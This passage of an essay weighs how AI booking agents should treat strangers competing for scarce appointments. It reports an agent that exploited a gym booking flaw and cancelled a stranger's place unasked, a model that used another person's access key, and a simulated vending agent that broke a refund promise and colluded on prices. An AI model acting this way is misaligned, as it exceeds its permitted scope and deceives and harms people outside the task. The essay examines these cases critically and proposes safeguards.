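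The early bookings resemble what happens at the clinic, since they left less for other members but took nothing from any particular one. They were worse in that the agent got round a limit that other members had to obey. The cancellation went much further, because the stranger lost a place they already held, and not because they were slow. It was also a bad exchange, since the stranger went from first to last so that Bird could move up by one.

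Nobody has independently confirmed the story. Many readers were suspicious because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. He has reportedly deleted his post and declined a BBC interview. Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had answered a request for comment when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* appeared. The Australian government's cyber security agency published a notice about the case the next day, but the notice relied on ABC's report (ASD, 2026). Still, nothing in the account is technically surprising. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had simply found an existing flaw faster than a person would.

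The flaw was the software maker's fault, but that hardly excuses the cancellation. A clinic's bad booking rule may excuse patients who book quickly, because the clinic has invited them to do so, whereas no gym invites its members to remove one another from a list.

It is harder to say who should answer for it. Engadget asks whether Bird should have told the agent not to hack anything or kick anyone off the list. Few people would think to do that, just as few people sending a friend to buy bread would tell him not to steal it. IBTimes UK explains that under Australian criminal law, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird apparently didn't know until afterwards, and a program can't be put on trial. So the stranger's best protection would have been an agent that refused to do it.

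### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version distinguishes the people Claude works for from everyone else it deals with, whose wellbeing Claude should also care about. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who stays within the task and doesn't harm or deceive outsiders for a client.

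Claude is supposed to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe it is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard for harm it causes directly than for harm others cause with its help, and to a stricter standard for actions it takes unprompted than for those it is told to take. The gym cancellation was direct, irreversible and, on Bird's account, never requested, so nearly all of these considerations weigh against it. An ordinary clinic booking is easy to justify because the user asked for it and any one stranger loses very little.

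One part of the constitution comes close to addressing the problem of the ninety patients. Since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. This is mainly meant for dangerous questions that most people ask innocently. But with appointments, every sender is innocent and the harm comes from their number. The best policy for everyone who sends "book me the first free appointment" would still have to account for what happens when ninety people send it. Anthropic also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes add up, and it recommends asking what principles one would want other agents in the same position to follow.

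In the December 2025 version of its equivalent, the *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to keep to the scope the user has agreed to, to avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to check with the user when an action could have serious consequences. That would rule out cancelling a stranger's place without asking the user. But the emphasis is on side effects the user might not want, and a user may be happy for other patients to lose their chance. Elsewhere, the document forbids breaking the law for a user.

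OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit users from engaging in illegal activity or breaking into other people's systems. A ticket reseller who breaks ticket laws would violate them, but a patient who uses an agent to book one appointment would not.

None of these documents limits how many tickets one person may buy or how often an agent may reload a page. They also don't settle whether an agent must obey website terms that ban agents, although a professional of the kind Anthropic describes would normally respect the other party's rules. Developers' guidance is therefore much clearer about harming one person than about slightly reducing the chances of a thousand people.

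### Whether agents follow the rules

Models don't always follow these documents. Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.6, the model Bird used, describes a case in which the model needed to log in to a code-sharing service, found an access key that belonged to someone else, and used it without asking.

For *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, and it arranged with competing agents to keep prices up. It showed signs of knowing that the business was simulated, and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but a real user might also tell an agent to get them an appointment, "whatever it takes".

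OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do what Bird's agent did. He gave no figures, and no published test seems to have measured how often they refuse. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by copying the gym's booking site, including its flaw, filling the waiting list with invented members, and giving several agents Bird's request a few hundred times each. To study aggregate harm, they could run the clinic with different numbers of agents and see whether any agent slows down, asks its user how urgent the appointment is, or mentions the other patients.

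Until there are such results, a booking site can't safely rely on other companies' agents to behave well. Andrew Kay, an engineer at the security company Illumio, argues that protection shouldn't depend only on whether an AI understands what is appropriate. In the gym's case, checking that the cancellation came from the member who made the booking would have been enough.

### Four policies for an agent

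All four policies below can include a ban on tampering with other people's bookings. They differ in what an agent does when its user asks for something scarce that many other people want. A useful test case is a man whose hands shake too much to fill in the booking page before it times out. Without an agent, he has no chance of getting an appointment, while everyone else has a 10% chance.

**One option is for the agent to serve its user without limit.** It reloads the page as fast as the site permits and takes the first place. The man with the tremor benefits, at least until a hundred other people have agents. This approach has a respectable model in the law. The British barrister Henry Brougham said in 1820 that an advocate, in doing his duty, knows only one person in all the world, his client. But such devotion is easier to defend in a court, where the other side has an advocate too and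 a judge decides between them, than at the clinic, where several hundred people don't know that anyone is competing with them.

An agent could **refuse contested bookings**. This would protect people who search by hand, provided the agent can recognise a contest, but the man with the tremor would again have no chance. The developer could make an exception for disabled users, but the man would have to disclose his disability to a technology company to get help with a form, and others could falsely claim to be disabled. Refusal also wouldn't remove the advantage of a patient whose secretary books for her.

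**The agent acts at a human pace and makes one request per person.** It fills in the form for the man but gives him no head start. If every agent did this, each of the 1,000 people, including him, would have about a 10% chance. Of the four policies, this comes closest to giving him access without giving him an advantage.

Limiting agents to a human pace is difficult because it is unclear what that pace should be. Even an agent that checks for cancelled appointments only once an hour does so through the night, and a woman who checks every twelve hours would find one before the agent only about one time in 24. To give her an even chance, the agent would have to check as rarely as she does. Its user might reasonably object, but the agent would still save him the trouble of looking, which is the main benefit for many users, and certainly for someone with a tremor. A limit of one request per person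 is also hard to enforce, because a developer can apply it only to its own accounts, so someone with agents from two companies could make two requests.

**Comply and tell the user about the effect on others.** The agent might say that the clinic is short of appointments and ask whether the user could wait until next month. If 30 of the ninety users agreed to wait, 40 appointments would remain for the 910 people searching by hand, and their chance of getting one would rise from 1.1% to 4.4%. Users who urgently need an appointment lose nothing, and the decision stays with the person who knows how urgent it is. The man with the tremor keeps his access, though he may resent being reminded about other people each time he uses the only method he can.

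It is unclear how many people would agree to wait. An experiment on cheating gives some reason to think that wording matters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People seem more willing to benefit from something questionable if they don't have to spell it out. An agent that states the effect on others makes this somewhat harder, but taking an appointment isn't cheating, and many users would probably dismiss the message as they dismiss cookie notices.

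Timing also matters. Bird's agent was open about what it had done to the stranger, but only afterwards, when nobody could reverse it. ASD recommends that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly where it may deal with other users of a service. If an appointment may be taken within a minute, the agent would have to ask for approval when the user first gives it the errand.

### If one company holds back and another doesn't

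Developers can object that restraint is pointless because a competitor's users will take the places. Suppose two companies each have 50 users among the clinic's 1,000 patients, and their agents always win. One company then slows its agents to a human pace.

| What happens | Places the fast agents leave | Everyone else's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company slows its agents | 0 | 0% |
| One does, and its users stay | 50 | 5.3% |
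| One does, and 30 of its users switch to the other | 20 | 2.2% |
| One does, and all its users switch | 0 | 0% |

The objection is therefore wrong as long as most users stay with the first company and each takes only one appointment. It would be right if the competitor already had a hundred users at the clinic, because their agents would take every appointment whatever the first company did. Users would also have a strong reason to switch, because the slowed agent cuts their chance of an appointment from 100% to about 5%, while the competitor's agent still gets one every time.

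Refusing contested bookings also encourages users to switch companies, and it is worse for the man with the tremor, who has to switch or go without. Telling users about other patients drives fewer users away because they can ignore the message, but that also means it frees fewer places.

The objection is much weaker against a ban on tampering. If a company's agent leaves a stranger's booking alone, the stranger is protected unless another agent happens to tamper with the same booking. Few users would switch companies to get an agent that can delete other people from a list.

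A company would lose less by holding its agents to a human pace if its competitors did the same. The clinic could publish how often an agent may check and how many requests each patient may make, and companies could program their agents to obey without putting their own users at a disadvantage to a competitor's. Companies could not ensure that programs like OpenClaw obey, because people run them on their own computers and can choose which model to use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) raises the prospect of billions of agents acting for people, and a hundred that ignore the limit would be enough to take all the clinic's appointments. The clinic would have to enforce the limit itself or hold a draw, in which a faster agent gains no advantage and the man with the tremor can still let his agent enter for him.
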